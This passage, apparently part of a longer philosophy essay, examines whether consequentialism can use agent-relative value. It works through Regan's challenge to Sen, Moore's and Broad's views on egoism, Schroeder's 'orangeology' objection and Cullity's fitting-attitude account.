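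Near the end of the paper, Regan imagines a third party who has lost patience with this indirect approach and wants both sides to say what the good is and argue for it, after which everyone would know whether it is neutral or relative. Regan sympathizes, and says that any consequentialist should ideally explain why the things they call good are good, though nobody has done this entirely satisfactorily. He suspects that people are drawn to evaluator relativity because they think any argument that could explain why there is objective value at all would also explain why there are several equally objective points of view on it. He disagrees but offers no argument against this idea, which he gives as a further reason for admitting that his case for neutral value is not ultimately satisfying by itself.

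## Why act on one's own point of view

Regan asks why Jones should act on the ranking that goes with being Tommy's father, when he can judge outcomes just as correctly from Smith's position. Sen's reply directly followed Regan's paper in the same 1983 issue of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. In a passage that Thomas quotes, Sen says that making a function relative to a variable does not rule out the "peculiar relevance" of one value of that variable. Here the variable is a person's role in the state of affairs. An evaluator can work out how the outcome ranks for each role, but one role is his own, and Sen holds that this "closes" the relativised system and determines its solution.

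### What closing the system adds

A relative ranking is incomplete until someone specifies a position from which to evaluate. For example, there is no definite answer to how bad Tommy's broken leg is until someone specifies a position, but once Jones puts in his own, the answer follows. Similarly, an economic model with more unknowns than equations has no single solution until an economist adds an equation.

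Sen is right that this gives Jones a definite instruction, but Regan never denied it. In Regan's imagined conversation, Jones knows exactly what the theory requires of him. But other rules would close the system just as well. A theory could require each agent to act on the ranking of the oldest person in town, or of whoever the act will affect most. Ties aside, either rule would pick out one position in every case. So Sen needs a reason for closing the system with the agent's own role, but to say that Jones has this role is just to say that he occupies the position empirically.

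Chess shows why acting on one's own point of view seems natural. A good player can say which move is best for White and which is best for Black. She makes White's move because she is playing White, and it would be odd to ask her for a further reason. But that reason is sufficient only because the game gives each player the aim of winning. The aim is not part of her evaluations of the board, since her opponent and the spectators can share them. Sen's agent is in the same position as the player if morality also assigns each person a side, and Regan asks why it should.

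Perhaps Sen meant the stronger claim that to evaluate an outcome just is to judge it from one's own role. When Jones works out how the accident ranks for Smith, he would then be calculating Smith's evaluation, not making one himself. If so, Jones occupies the father's position evaluatively, since his role as an evaluator requires him to give that position special prominence. But Sen would have to say what Jones's evaluation contains that his calculation lacks. If both judgements are only about how bad the accident is relative to some position, they differ only in that one of the positions is in fact Jones's. If Jones's evaluation also contains the thought that the position is *his*, Sen's reply depends on what such "I"-thoughts can contribute to an evaluation.

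Thomas, who uses Sen's structure for reasons and not for values, deliberately limits the part roles play. On his account, an agent's role or location is either that of the doer or that of a viewer of a potential act. This helps Sen in one respect, because anyone who asks "What shall I do?" must be the doer of the act he decides on, so he does not have to select that role from a list.

Franz can prevent two murders only by committing one. Being the doer makes the choice his, and it also makes the murder worse relative to him. For Jones, being the doer only makes the choice his. He is the doer whichever boy he helps, and Tommy ranks higher for him because he is Tommy's father. The fact that the choice is Jones's does not show that he should make it as Tommy's father. Even in Franz's case, being the doer is not enough to show that he should act on his own ranking, because a neutral consequentialist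 is also the doer of his own acts and still goes by a ranking that gives this no weight.

### Where explanation stops

A defender of relative value might offer no further justification for the principle that each agent should act on their own ranking, on the grounds that every theory leaves some principle unexplained. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, a classic defence of utilitarianism, gives a reason for accepting such principles. If proving a principle means inferring it from premises on which its certainty depends, no first principle can be proved, because those premises would be the real first principles. This applies equally to the principle that everyone should bring about the best outcome and to its relative counterpart.

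Sidgwick still thought that one could sometimes argue a person out of a first principle, depending on how they stated it. In his view, if an egoist claims only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end, nobody can prove to him that the difference between his own happiness and another's is not all-important for him. But if the egoist adds that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, for instance because nature designed him to seek it, one can point out that his happiness is no more important from that point of view than the equal happiness of anybody else.

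Jones is safe from this argument, since he does not say that Tommy's recovery matters more than John's from the point of view of the universe. The cautious egoist is also safe, but because he no longer claims that his happiness is good, only that he ought to pursue it, so no judgement of goodness supports his principle. Regan makes a similar point about Moore, who said that egoists must contradict themselves. Regan agrees with Bernard Williams that they need not, but thinks Moore should have said that they do if they present egoism as a form of consequentialism. Jones's claim lies somewhere between those of the two egoists, because he calls Tommy's recovery good, but only relative to himself. He needs this claim to support an "ought" better than the cautious egoist's silence about goodness does.

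So far, neither the neutral nor the relative theory has an advantage in explaining why anyone should promote the good. A neutral theorist can say that calling an outcome good partly means that people ought to bring it about. But a relative theorist can equally well say that calling an outcome good relative to Jones partly means that Jones ought to bring it about. Regan's objection to a goodness that is only a label for what Jones must produce then applies to neutral goodness too. If the meaning of "good" does not include this link with action, both theories need a further principle to supply it.

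Regan's claim that neutral theories explain more completely must therefore rest on their having only one ranking of goodness, which leaves no question of which ranking to act on. But neutral theorists face a similar question. They accept that outcomes are better or worse *for* particular people, so they have to say why Jones should go by what is good and not by what is good for Jones. Parfit (1984) describes a dispute of this kind in *Reasons and Persons*. The consequentialist Hastings Rashdall had asked how it can be reasonable for a man to take the point of view of the part once he knows that the whole exists. Parfit imagines an egoist replying that the question is what it is rational for *him* to do, and that he is not the whole.

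Regan could answer that the egoist is choosing between goodness and his own benefit. A consequentialist has at least a familiar reason to prefer goodness, since consequentialism was supposed to be about goodness. The relative theorist cannot give this reason for preferring Jones's ranking to Smith's, because on that theory both are rankings of goodness. I think Regan's comparison holds in this narrower form.

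A neutral theory that simply adds up murders fully explains why Franz ought to commit one murder to prevent two. But anyone who is sure that Franz must not do this will think the theory fully explains something false, and may reasonably prefer a theory that gives the right verdict, even if it leaves a question open. Regan says that he leans towards consequentialism, so he may find the neutral theory's verdict easier to accept than they do.

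Some principles are more satisfying places for explanation to stop than others. Consequentialism is attractive partly because it seems that bringing about the best available outcome can hardly be wrong. Douglas Portmore argues that an agent-relative theory can preserve this "Compelling Idea" and still allow for constraints. Schroeder disagrees. The idea may not remain compelling when "best" becomes "best relative to the agent", and if it does not, the relative principle is a less natural place for explanation to stop.

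### The parallel with belief

In forming beliefs, everyone seems to start from their own point of view without having to show that it is special. Huemer (2011) defends an agent-centred view of evidence in *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms*. Suppose that having a certain intuition would give me some justification for believing a proposition, and I learn for certain that you have had that intuition. Suppose also that I have no more reason to doubt your reliability than my own. On an agent-neutral view, your intuition gives me just as much justification as mine would, whereas on an agent-centred view it sometimes gives me less, or none.

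Huemer thinks the agent-centred view is correct at the most basic level. If something appears true to me, and I have no specific reason to doubt it, I have at least some justification for believing it. I don't first have to gather evidence that my appearances are reliable. If I did, I could never begin, because I could gather that evidence only by relying on further appearances, which would need checking too. Other people's appearances count for me only once I have reason to think those people are reliable.

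This looks like what Jones needs, since he too goes by his own point of view and says that everyone else should go by theirs. Huemer's egoist gives the same reply when asked what is so special about him. He is an egoist rather than an egotist, because he thinks that all people should serve their own interests.

But Huemer raises a difficulty for extending this reply to belief. All value may be relative, but truth is not. If two people have many conflicting intuitions, at most one of them can be reliably correct, so a person who always sides with his own intuitions implies that he is the more reliable one. By this argument, favouring oneself is easier to justify in ethics than in belief. Regan draws the opposite conclusion from the same difference. He argues that one has an obvious reason to act on one's own beliefs because truth is not relative, and that this reason does not extend to acting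 on one's own ranking when value is relative.

The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different objections. Huemer raises a difficulty about conceit, which does not apply to Jones because he claims no superiority over Smith. Regan objects that Jones has no reason for his choice. Someone who acts on his own belief, as in the case of the clinic and the school, thinks that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. Jones does not think Smith is mistaken about how the outcomes rank relative to either father, so they have no disagreement in which Jones could favor his own belief.

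Huemer's regress argument does not help Jones either. It works because I can learn how things appear to you only through how they appear to me. But Jones can learn Smith's ranking as directly as his own, since he can work out both from the facts about who is whose father. The order in which he must learn things therefore does not require him to begin with Tommy.

In belief, moreover, one's own point of view is only a starting point. Huemer thinks that in practice people should behave much as a neutral view would require. We all know, for example, that when somebody seems to see a squirrel, there almost always is one, and we should sometimes defer to people who are more reliable than us. Jones, however, would have no reason to adopt Smith's ranking even if Smith were by far the better judge of medicine and morals.

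Huemer allows that I can be justified in not believing something even when I know that you are justified in believing it and each of us knows all of the other's evidence. This resembles how Jones and Smith each approve of what the other does. But when two people contradict each other, at most one of them is right. If the fathers' rankings worked like that, Jones would have to regard Smith's ranking as justified but mistaken, and he would again be unable to explain why Smith acted rightly.

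### The parallel with time

People also act on their present evaluations without asking what is special about the present. If my views about what matters change next year, I will act on the new ones then, but today I act on the ones I have. A defender of relative value could say that "because it is mine" is no worse a reason for acting on an evaluation than "because it is what I think now". Regan's point about belief applies here too. I normally act on my present view rather than last year's because I think last year's was mistaken.

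Philosophers have found it worth asking why one should act on one's own point of view when the evaluation itself gives weight to the present. Sidgwick observed that egoists ask utilitarians why anyone should sacrifice his own happiness for the greater happiness of another. He thought egoists should then have to say why anyone should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater future one. According to common sense, it is paradoxical to ask why one should seek one's own happiness on the whole. But Sidgwick could not see how followers of Hume, who think the permanent self is a fiction, could dismiss the question as absurd.

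Parfit finds another argument in this passage, one that does not depend on any view about the self. The word "I" picks out one person among many, just as "now" picks out one time among many, and someone deciding how to act is asking "What shall I do *now*?" The Self-interest Theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, treats the two words differently, since the agent may favour himself over other people but must care equally about every part of his own life. Parfit calls this theory incompletely relative. He contrasts it with impartial benevolence and with the Present-aim Theory, whose simplest form is that each person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires.

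| Theory | Special weight for the agent? | Special weight for what the agent now wants or values? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial benevolence | No | No |
| Self-interest Theory | Yes | No |
| Present-aim Theory | Yes | Yes |

Parfit begins his "appeal to full relativity" with the claim that if reasons can be relative to an agent, they can be relative to the agent at the time of acting. In the appeal's bolder form, the claim is that they must be. When Rashdall's opponent insists on going by his own point of view, a Present-aim Theorist can tell him to go by his *present* point of view. Parfit is discussing reasons, not the value of outcomes, but his argument also exposes a gap in Sen's reply.

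Suppose that Jones will adopt a girl, Anna, next month, but she is still a stranger to him. Today he can pay for the treatment of either Anna or an unrelated child who needs it slightly more. Treating the other child ranks higher relative to Jones's position today, but treating Anna ranks higher relative to his position next month. Both positions are his own, so telling him to act on his own position does not determine which ranking he should act on. Sen would have to add that the relevant position is the one the agent has at the time of acting. The fact that today's position is his cannot justify this addition, since next month's position will be his as well. It is also not obvious that today's position should take priority, since a prospective parent who already favours the child he is about to adopt does not seem to be making a mistake.

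Schroeder mentions Jennie Louise and Michael Smith as defenders of full relativity, which makes value relative to times as well as to agents. This view would forbid Raskolnikov to kill now to prevent his own later killing spree. But it makes Regan's question harder to answer, because Jones must explain why he acts on one of his own rankings rather than those he has at other times, as well as why he ignores another person's.

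The alternative is to hold that it matters who is affected but not when. *Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1984) shows how difficult this is to defend. It imagines a man called Proximus, who knowingly postpones pains even though this makes them much worse, because he cares less about what is further in the future. The best objection to Proximus is that a pain is no less painful for being in the future. An egoist who uses this objection undermines his own theory, because a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's. Jones would have the same difficulty, since Tommy's fracture is no more painful than an identical fracture of John's.

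Parfit describes a patient who wakes up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of agonizing surgery yesterday, which a drug has made him forget, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope that they had already had the ten hours, and most would not call this hope irrational. If they are right, the timing of a pain can matter, contrary to the view that it matters who suffers but not when.

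Sidgwick offers a better reason for treating persons and times differently. In a passage that Parfit quotes in *Reasons and Persons*, Sidgwick says that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that he does not see how anyone could prove that it should not also be fundamental in determining an individual's ultimate aims. Unlike a moment, a person has a life of his own to lead. Jones can therefore say more than "because it is mine", though Parfit, whose view of the self is closer to Hume's, thinks the distinction between lives is less deep than Sidgwick supposed. Even if Sidgwick was right, the separateness of persons is a fact about people, not a judgement that some outcome is good. It would give Jones a reason to act on his own ranking, but it would not restore the consequentialist explanation that Regan says is missing.

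Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, thinks that Parfit demands too much argument. Adams does not find the Self-interest Theory plausible, but he does not see why those who do should need special support for giving one relation an importance they deny to another. Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he would not give to the smell of eucalyptus, without arguing for it. Both sides ultimately rely on intuition. Jones can say the same to Regan, and intuition supports him, because hardly anyone thinks that a father should act on his neighbour's ranking. But this intuition is about what fathers ought to do. If it justifies Jones in acting as Tommy's father, then the fact that Tommy's recovery is good relative to Jones has not explained why he should pursue it.

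## Whether "good relative to me" has a meaning

The dispute so far presupposes that Tommy's recovery can be better relative to Jones than relative to Smith, which some philosophers doubt. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness cannot belong to one person and not another. About a century later, Schroeder argued more cautiously that nobody had explained "good relative to" in a way that gave the notion any appeal. If the phrase means nothing, Jones has no relative rankings to choose between, and Regan's question about which one he should act on does not arise.

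### Moore on "my own good"

In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his book, Moore attacked the kind of egoism on which each person should regard his own greatest happiness as the only good thing. He thought this looked plausible mainly because people talk about "my own good" without asking what it could mean. According to Moore, if I get some pleasure, the pleasure and my possession of it are mine, but its goodness is not. If it is good that I have the pleasure, then my having it is "good absolutely". He thought a thing could not be good for only one person, just as it could not exist for only one person.

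His argument against egoism runs as follows:

1. When I call something my own good, I can mean only that a thing I have is good absolutely, or that my having it is good absolutely.
2. If it is good absolutely that I have something, everyone else has as much reason to aim at my having it as I do.
3. Egoists hold that each person's own happiness ought to be that person's sole ultimate end.
4. Given the first two premises, this can be true of a person's happiness only if it is the sole good, and so the only thing that anybody ought to aim at.
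5. Egoists must therefore say of each person's happiness that it is the only good thing there is.
6. One person's happiness is a different thing from another's, so they cannot each be the only good thing.

Moore called this an absolute contradiction. He also used the argument against Sidgwick, who thought egoism was rational and had spoken of an end that is rational *for* the egoist. Moore could find only four possible meanings of an end "for him", and thought none of them helped.

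| What "an end for him" might mean | Moore's reply |
|---|---|
| It will belong to him alone. | It is rational for him to aim at it only if his having it is good absolutely. |
| It is the only thing he ought to aim at. | That could be so only because aiming at it is his best way of promoting what is good absolutely. |
| He desires it or thinks it good. | If he is wrong, it is not a rational end. If he is right, it is good absolutely. |
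| It is especially fitting that he should aim at what is his. | Then both his having it and his aiming at it are good absolutely. |

The contradiction would remain even if people's interests never conflicted in practice. Sidgwick had thought that a God could reconcile duty with self-interest by ensuring that whatever made everyone happiest also made the agent happiest. Moore replied that this would change the facts without removing the contradiction, because two things cannot each be the sole good even if one act secures both.

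Moore's first premise is a problem for Jones too, even though he is not an egoist and does not think that Tommy's recovery is the only good thing. If "better relative to Jones" can only mean "better", then Jones's ranking implies that Tommy's recovery is better than John's, and Smith's ranking implies that it is worse. Rosati (2007), in an essay on Moore's challenge to the idea that something can be good *for* someone, notes that Michael Smith has drawn out the challenge's implications for agent-relative value.

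Moore's support for his first premise is weaker than his tone suggests. He is right that I don't own the goodness of my pleasure, but he needs a further argument to show that goodness is not a relation. A hill can be near me and far from you, although neither of us owns its nearness. Without that further argument, he gets a contradiction only by translating "better relative to Jones" into "better", which no one who believes in relative value would accept. According to *Common Themes* (2014), an essay on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's website, Sidgwick accepted a concept of agent-relative goodness that Moore did not, and used it to argue that egoism is consistent.

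### Broad's egoist

In *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942), C. D. Broad answered Moore without using any relative notion of goodness. He used "Smith's good" to mean only the good experiences and dispositions that are Smith's. Broad's egoist agrees that if an experience of his own is good, a precisely similar experience of yours is equally good. He denies only that he has a duty to produce good experiences without regard to who has them. He thinks he is directly obliged to produce them in himself, and that you are directly obliged to produce them in yourself. He doesn't contradict himself, because he never says that any one person's happiness is the only good. Bernard Williams also held that egoists need not contradict themselves, and Regan agreed with him in a 1983 paper.

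Broad thus accepts Moore's first premise and rejects the second. He says that egoists contradict Sidgwick's axiom that a rational being ought to aim at good generally and not just at some part of it. This axiom amounts to the view that everyone ought ultimately to aim at the same state of affairs, whereas egoists think there are as many ultimate ends as there are agents. In Broad's view, Moore assumed that there must be a single end, showed that egoism is inconsistent with this assumption, and then accused egoism of being inconsistent with itself.

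To be consistent, the egoist must deny that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers for one of Broad's cases, that one act would benefit the agent by 10 and harm someone else by 8, while another would benefit the agent by 9 and harm the other person by 1. The egoist must choose the first act, although it produces a net gain of 2 and the second a net gain of 8. Broad considers whether the value of the act itself could make up the difference. This might sometimes work for an extreme altruist, since people see value in self-sacrifice as such, but nobody sees value in sacrificing others for one's own benefit. So anyone who finds it self-evident that the right act produces the most good can reject egoism, though not on the ground that it contradicts itself.

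Broad thinks that common sense rejects both egoism and the neutral view, and he calls its position "self-referential altruism". On this view, people have obligations to benefit others, and the urgency of these obligations depends directly on how the others are related to them. An obligation to one person is more urgent than an obligation to another if it would be right to secure a certain minimum for the first person before considering the second. The higher this minimum, the greater the difference in urgency.

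Jones could adopt this view and say that Tommy's recovery and John's are equally good, but that he has a more urgent obligation to see to Tommy's. That would answer the charge of contradiction, but it would not help Sen, who wanted the difference between the fathers to lie in how good the outcomes are. Moore also asked what reason an egoist could have to aim at his own happiness if it is not good absolutely. Broad's egoist can avoid that question because he agrees that his happiness is good absolutely, but someone who thinks Tommy's recovery is better only relative to Jones has to answer it.

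### Regan and Rosati on "good for"

Twenty years after his paper on Sen, Regan (2003) argues in *How to Be a Moorean* that people need Moore's notion of good to regard themselves as agents at all. A creature with desires, and with further desires about which of them to satisfy, is still only a complicated mechanism for producing behaviour. An agent must also be able to ask whether her whole set of desires is worth acting on. No desire can answer this question, since it is about all of them, so she needs a standard that does not depend on what she wants. In Regan's example, Alice rescues a stranger from a burning building. A trained dog might have done the same, but Alice acts as an agent only if she sees the stranger's life as something to be preserved.

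Some philosophers prefer to start from what is good *for* people. Regan suspects this is partly because it seems less mysterious than what is simply good, but he thinks that is an illusion. We can describe what is good for Tommy in ordinary factual terms, such as a leg that heals straight, but we can describe what is simply good in such terms too. Neither description captures the idea that the thing should be aimed at, which is the source of the mystery.

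If Regan is right about agency, Jones needs a standard that is independent of his desires, but that standard could still differ from Smith's. A ranking based on fatherhood would not depend on what Jones wants, since under it even a cold father ought to care about his son's leg. So this argument counts against theories that base relative goodness on the agent's desires, but it does not rule out relative goodness.

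In *Why Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, Regan (2004) casts doubt on an idea many people would treat as an axiom, that morality is concerned with advancing the well-being of individuals. He accepts that we should all be concerned with what goes on in other people's lives, but asks whether this is an obligation to promote their well-being or an obligation of some other sort. As Rosati reports, he allows that the best theories of what is good and of what is good for people may pick out the same things. It is then unclear what "good for" adds. If Tommy's recovery is good, everyone already has a reason to care about it, and "for Tommy" may only specify whose life the good occurs in.

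Rosati answers that "good for" expresses a distinct relational value, which has its source in the value of persons. On her account, what benefits Tommy matters because Tommy himself matters. Regan had already written in the 2004 chapter that much of what goes on in his life has intrinsic value, but that when he asks himself whether some deep personal worth makes it important, he does not find any. He traces the idea of "good for" to our experience of wanting and needing things, while Rosati traces it to our experience of loving people and seeing them suffer or thrive.

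Even if Rosati is right, Sen gains little. Rosati holds that what is good for a person gives everyone a reason to act. Since the broken leg is bad for Tommy, Smith has a reason to help him, just as Jones does. Rosati can still explain why fathers mostly look after their own children, because she thinks it makes sense to divide the work and attend to the people we know well and can best help. But this explanation is neutral, and it would not imply that Kimbo should save his daughter when he could save two other children instead. Her account helps Sen only against Moore's first premise, by offering a way in which goodness could be a relation to a person.

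One can also take the opposite combination of views. Hurka (2020), in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, agrees with Moore about benefit and argues that any useful notion of "good for" is either merely descriptive or reducible to "simply good". Yet Schroeder reports that in 2003 Hurka used a concept of agent-relative goodness, which depends on a person's point of view and gives that person a reason that others may lack. Whether "good for" makes sense is therefore a separate question from whether "good relative to" does.

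### Agent-Relative Orangeology

Schroeder does not object to "good for", but he challenges the theory he calls Agent-Relative Teleology, on which every agent ought always to do whatever will bring about the most of what is good relative to that agent. He grants that a theory can legitimately have a separate ranking of outcomes for each agent, where ordinary consequentialism has only one. But we know what the consequentialist's ranking measures, because one outcome ranks above another when things would be better if it came about. Adding a ranking for each agent does not explain what those rankings measure.

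One possibility is that "good relative to" just names whatever relation makes the theory yield the right verdicts, and there is nothing more to know about it. Schroeder argues that any other word would then do just as well. He invents Agent-Relative Orangeology, on which every agent ought always to do whatever will bring about the most of what is *orange* relative to that agent. Being orange relative to Franz is again just standing in whatever relation to him makes the theory work, so the two theories differ only in name.

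In Schroeder's comparison, learning that murdering would be less orange relative to Franz would not help anyone understand why he must not murder. If the relative theory seems to explain more when stated with the word "good", that must be because we already understand something by the word. Regan had complained that if "good" means only what Jones must produce, it cannot explain why he must produce it. Schroeder's comparison suggests that people overlook this problem because "good" is a familiar word, so they mistake a label for an explanation.

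Schroeder also denies that the relative theory is simpler than the ordinary view that some acts are just wrong. Someone with the ordinary view needs only one list of wrong acts, whereas a relative theorist needs a list for each agent, because the fact that Franz's murders are worse relative to Franz than other people's is separate from the fact that Hans's are worse relative to Hans. This objection seems overstated, since a relative theorist can cover every agent with the general claim that each agent's own murders are worse relative to that agent than other people's. But this claim is no simpler than saying that nobody may murder even to prevent more murders, so the relative theory gains no advantage in simplicity.

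### Looking for the phrase in English

A defender has to show that we have some grasp of relative goodness before we learn the theory in order to escape the comparison with orange. Schroeder looks for a phrase in ordinary English that expresses it. "Good for" does not match, because rain is good for trees, which are not agents, and special duties often require people to do what is worse for themselves. The phrase does differ in meaning from "good", since a tax policy can be good for somebody's friends without being good, and the reverse can also be true.

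Sen, Hurka and Portmore use "from the point of view of" instead of "relative to." On one interpretation, something is good from Sen's point of view if Sen could truly say "That is good." Schroeder objects that if English had a phrase that worked like this, it would work with other statements too. Sen can truly say "I published an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 1982," but Schroeder cannot say "From Sen's point of view, I published an article there in 1982."

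This interpretation also treats "good" as an indexical, a word like "I" or "here" that refers to different things depending on who uses it. Franz could then say that Hans says something true when he calls his own murders worse than Franz's, but that they are not worse. This sounds like a contradiction. Real indexicals don't raise this problem. If Hans says "I am in Boston", Franz can agree that Hans has said something true, even though Franz is not in Boston.

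If "good" were an indexical, the theory would also lose the idea Portmore finds most attractive in it, that it is always permissible for anyone to bring about the best outcome. Schroeder points out that when Franz says "best", he would mean best relative to Franz. Suppose that by committing one murder, Hans can prevent Franz and Jens from committing one each. It is better relative to Franz for Hans to kill, since this spares Franz from becoming a murderer. But Franz agrees that Hans must not kill. So Franz has to say that Hans is not permitted to bring about the best outcome, and the attractive idea is false when Franz states it. Likewise, every other speaker can truly say only "It is always permissible for *me* to bring about the best outcome." It doesn't follow that this is permissible for everyone, just as it doesn't follow that everyone is here now because anyone can truly say "I am here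 now."

A defender could compare "best" to a pronoun instead. "Anyone may do what is best relative to her" can mean that each person may do what is best relative to herself, which is what the theory requires. It can also mean that anyone may do what is best relative to a particular woman the speaker is pointing at. If "best" contained a hidden pronoun, "Anyone may bring about the best outcome" should have both meanings, but Schroeder observes that English speakers notice no such ambiguity.

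Points of view might also work like times. "Jim is taller than Andy" can be true at one time and false at another, and perhaps statements can likewise be true from one point of view and false from another. Schroeder replies that this would have to hold for statements in general, and it makes no sense to say that Jim is taller than Andy from one point of view but not from another. I think this requirement is too strong, because a phrase can apply to only some kinds of statements. The church may be to the left of the town hall from the square, but adding "from the square" to a statement about Jim's height would make no sense. Similarly, "from Jones's point of view" might apply only to evaluations. But we already understand "left" without a theory, whereas when people say that the accident is worse from Jones's point of view, they usually mean that it affects him more or that he minds it more.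 A defender still has to explain what else they might mean.

Schroeder finds only one interpretation that makes independent sense, on which "from Franz's point of view" works like "Franz believes that". But then the theory explains constraints only if points of view are systematically wrong, because one murder by Franz is not worse, in the non-relative sense, than two murders, one by Hans and one by Jens. This is so whether a point of view consists of what Franz believes, what he ought to believe, or how he ought to treat things as being.

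### Attitudes in place of beliefs

A defender can avoid this result by distinguishing what is good relative to a person's point of view from what is good according to it. Fritzson (2016) recognizes that this requires a positive account of being good relative to a point of view. On his account, a person's attitudes for and against things determine the relevant point of view. Being against something is not the same as believing it to be bad, so Franz can be more strongly against committing a murder himself than against two murders by others without having a false belief about which is worse. The account also gives the relation a meaning that anyone can understand without first learning a moral theory.

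But if attitudes alone determine the ranking, nothing in the ranking of a murderer who does not mind killing forbids him to kill. A father who cares nothing for Tommy would also be right, relative to himself, to think Tommy's broken leg unimportant. Sen wanted evaluations to vary with a person's position and not with the person who occupies it, but people in the same position can have different attitudes. Regan's question about whether one's desires are worth acting on also applies here. Someone who thinks all value depends on what people care about may accept these consequences. They are harder to accept for anyone who turned to relative value to explain constraints and parental duties, since these are supposed to bind people whatever their attitudes.

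### From relative reasons to relative values

Many philosophers would say they already understand relative value, because ethics has a familiar distinction between relative and neutral values. Michael Smith appeals to this distinction when he writes that a relational kind of goodness is not absurd. Schroeder replies that the only uncontroversial distinction is between kinds of *reason*, and that Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism*, moved from reasons to values without explaining how relative and neutral values differ.

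Nagel began by distinguishing neutral reasons, which everyone has, from relative reasons, which only some people have. This initial distinction has nothing to do with constraints. If everyone, whatever they are like, has a reason not to murder, that reason is neutral by Nagel's definition, yet it could explain why Franz, Hans and Jens are each forbidden to murder.

Nagel then stipulated that every reason is a reason to *promote* some state of affairs. This rules out a reason simply not to murder. It leaves reasons to promote the state in which Franz does not murder, the state in which Hans does not, and so on. If everyone had all these reasons equally, Franz would have as much reason to prevent Hans's murder as to avoid his own, and the constraint would disappear. Keeping it requires saying that Franz has a special reason to promote the state in which Franz does not murder. Constraints therefore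 require relative reasons only because of Nagel's stipulation.

Finally, Nagel replaced talk of reasons with talk of values. When everyone has a reason to promote something, it is natural to think that it is good in some way. By analogy, when only Franz has a reason to promote something, it must be good relative to Franz. Schroeder objects that this assumes that a value lies behind every reason, which is what a consequentialist ought to show. He also points out that Nagel could not have distinguished values as he distinguished reasons. If he had, relative values would have been things that are good for some people but not for everyone, and "good for" is a different relation from "good relative to".

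Schroeder concludes that people have drawn the distinction between agent-relative and neutral value only to give this kind of account of cases like constraints. If *Common Themes* is right about Sidgwick, this history starts too late, because Sidgwick used a notion of agent-relative goodness to defend the consistency of egoism well before Nagel. But Sidgwick's use does not clearly show that he understood the notion independently of what people ought to do, since he needed it to describe an end that each egoist ought to pursue and others need not. A notion can also be perfectly clear even if somebody introduced it to match a set of reasons. If "good relative to Jones" just means "what Jones has reason to promote", its meaning is clear, but it cannot explain why Jones has those reasons.

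### Relative goodness as a theoretical posit

Schroeder himself allows that "good relative to" could be a theoretical posit, as electrons were. Physicists had no everyday idea of electrons to start from. We know about electrons through the theory that mentions them, and we believe in them because that theory explains so much. If "good relative to" is a posit of this kind, the lack of an English phrase for it would be no objection, and the theory that uses it could be true despite Schroeder's arguments.

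We have reason to accept a posit when it does more than restate the facts that led people to introduce it. Relative scores do a little more than that. They handle Franz's constraint and Jones's duty to his son with a single relation, and they have consequences for cases nobody used in setting them. For example, suppose that helping Tommy scores 3 relative to Jones, helping John scores 1, and helping neither scores 0. Jones can either help John for certain or try a treatment on Tommy that may fail. If he ought to maximize the expected score, he should try the treatment whenever its chance of success is better than one in three. One could check this against what people think a father should do.

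However, scores for how orange an outcome is relative to Jones would give the same advice. If the posit succeeded, that would be evidence that some ranking for each agent fits our moral judgements, but not that it ranks outcomes by goodness. Regan's dispute with Sen is about goodness, because consequentialists wanted to explain right action by how good its outcomes are. Schroeder similarly says that the theory's claimed benefits, unlike those of positing electrons, all depend on its seeming to be about what "good" ordinarily means.

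People hope for good outcomes and regret bad ones, even when they have nothing to decide. The ranking relative to Jones would therefore count as a ranking of goodness only if it bore on how he should feel about Tommy's accident as well as on what he should do. "Orange relative to Jones" has no such connection with hope or regret. Several defenders of relative value, including Portmore, Hurka and Smith, try to supply the connection by explaining goodness relative to a person in terms of the attitudes that are fitting for that person.

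## Relative value as what it is fitting for each person to prefer

An attitude is fitting when its object merits it, as a brave act merits admiration. Several defenders of relative value use this notion to explain what "good relative to" means. On their account, an outcome is good relative to a person when it is fitting for that person to favour it, and better relative to them than another outcome when it is fitting for them to prefer it. Tommy's broken leg is worse relative to Jones, his father, than relative to Smith, a neighbour, because it merits more distress from Jones. People can understand this without first learning a theory of right action, so the account may meet Schroeder's demand that "good relative to" be given a meaning.

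### What makes an attitude fitting

Cullity (2015), in *Neutral and Relative Value*, uses "fitting" for the relation we have in mind when we call something praiseworthy, desirable or shameful. A praiseworthy act merits praise. But we sometimes use words of this kind only to describe an effect. Someone who calls a lecture boring may mean that it bores people, not that it merits boredom.

Fittingness in this sense is different from being appropriate all things considered. A joke can be funny, and so merit amusement, even when it would be wrong to laugh because someone at the table is in mourning. Fittingness is also different from having a reason for an attitude. In an example Cullity borrows from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers me a million dollars to form a preference for drinking a toxin, whether or not I then drink it. The money gives me a good reason to have the preference,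 but it does not make drinking the toxin preferable.

Philosophers disagree about how goodness is connected with fitting attitudes. Followers of Franz Brentano and A. C. Ewing define being good as meriting favour. Followers of Moore agree that good things merit favour but deny that goodness consists in this. Cullity does not take sides. He needs only the observation that whether something merits a response can depend on who is responding. A plate of oysters may be desirable for you, because you would enjoy it, but not for me. In such cases fittingness relates an object and a response to a particular person, so the object's goodness is relative to that person too.

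### The parents whose children both get jobs

Cullity begins with two parents whose children are competing for one job. One parent's daughter gets it and the other's son does not. It makes sense for the first parent to celebrate and for the second to be disappointed, and it would be a mistake to ask which of them is correct. But this does not yet establish relative value, because they may be reacting to different things, the daughter's success and the son's failure.

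In the revised example, the children apply for different, equally good jobs, and both succeed. Each parent can see that two good things have happened. Yet it is fitting for Cullity to celebrate his daughter's news and not your son's, and the reverse is true for you. Since you are both comparing the same two successes, this difference cannot arise because you are thinking about different events. Regan had objected that Jones and Smith see one broken leg under two descriptions. That is not a problem for this account, because the same injury can merit different responses from different people.

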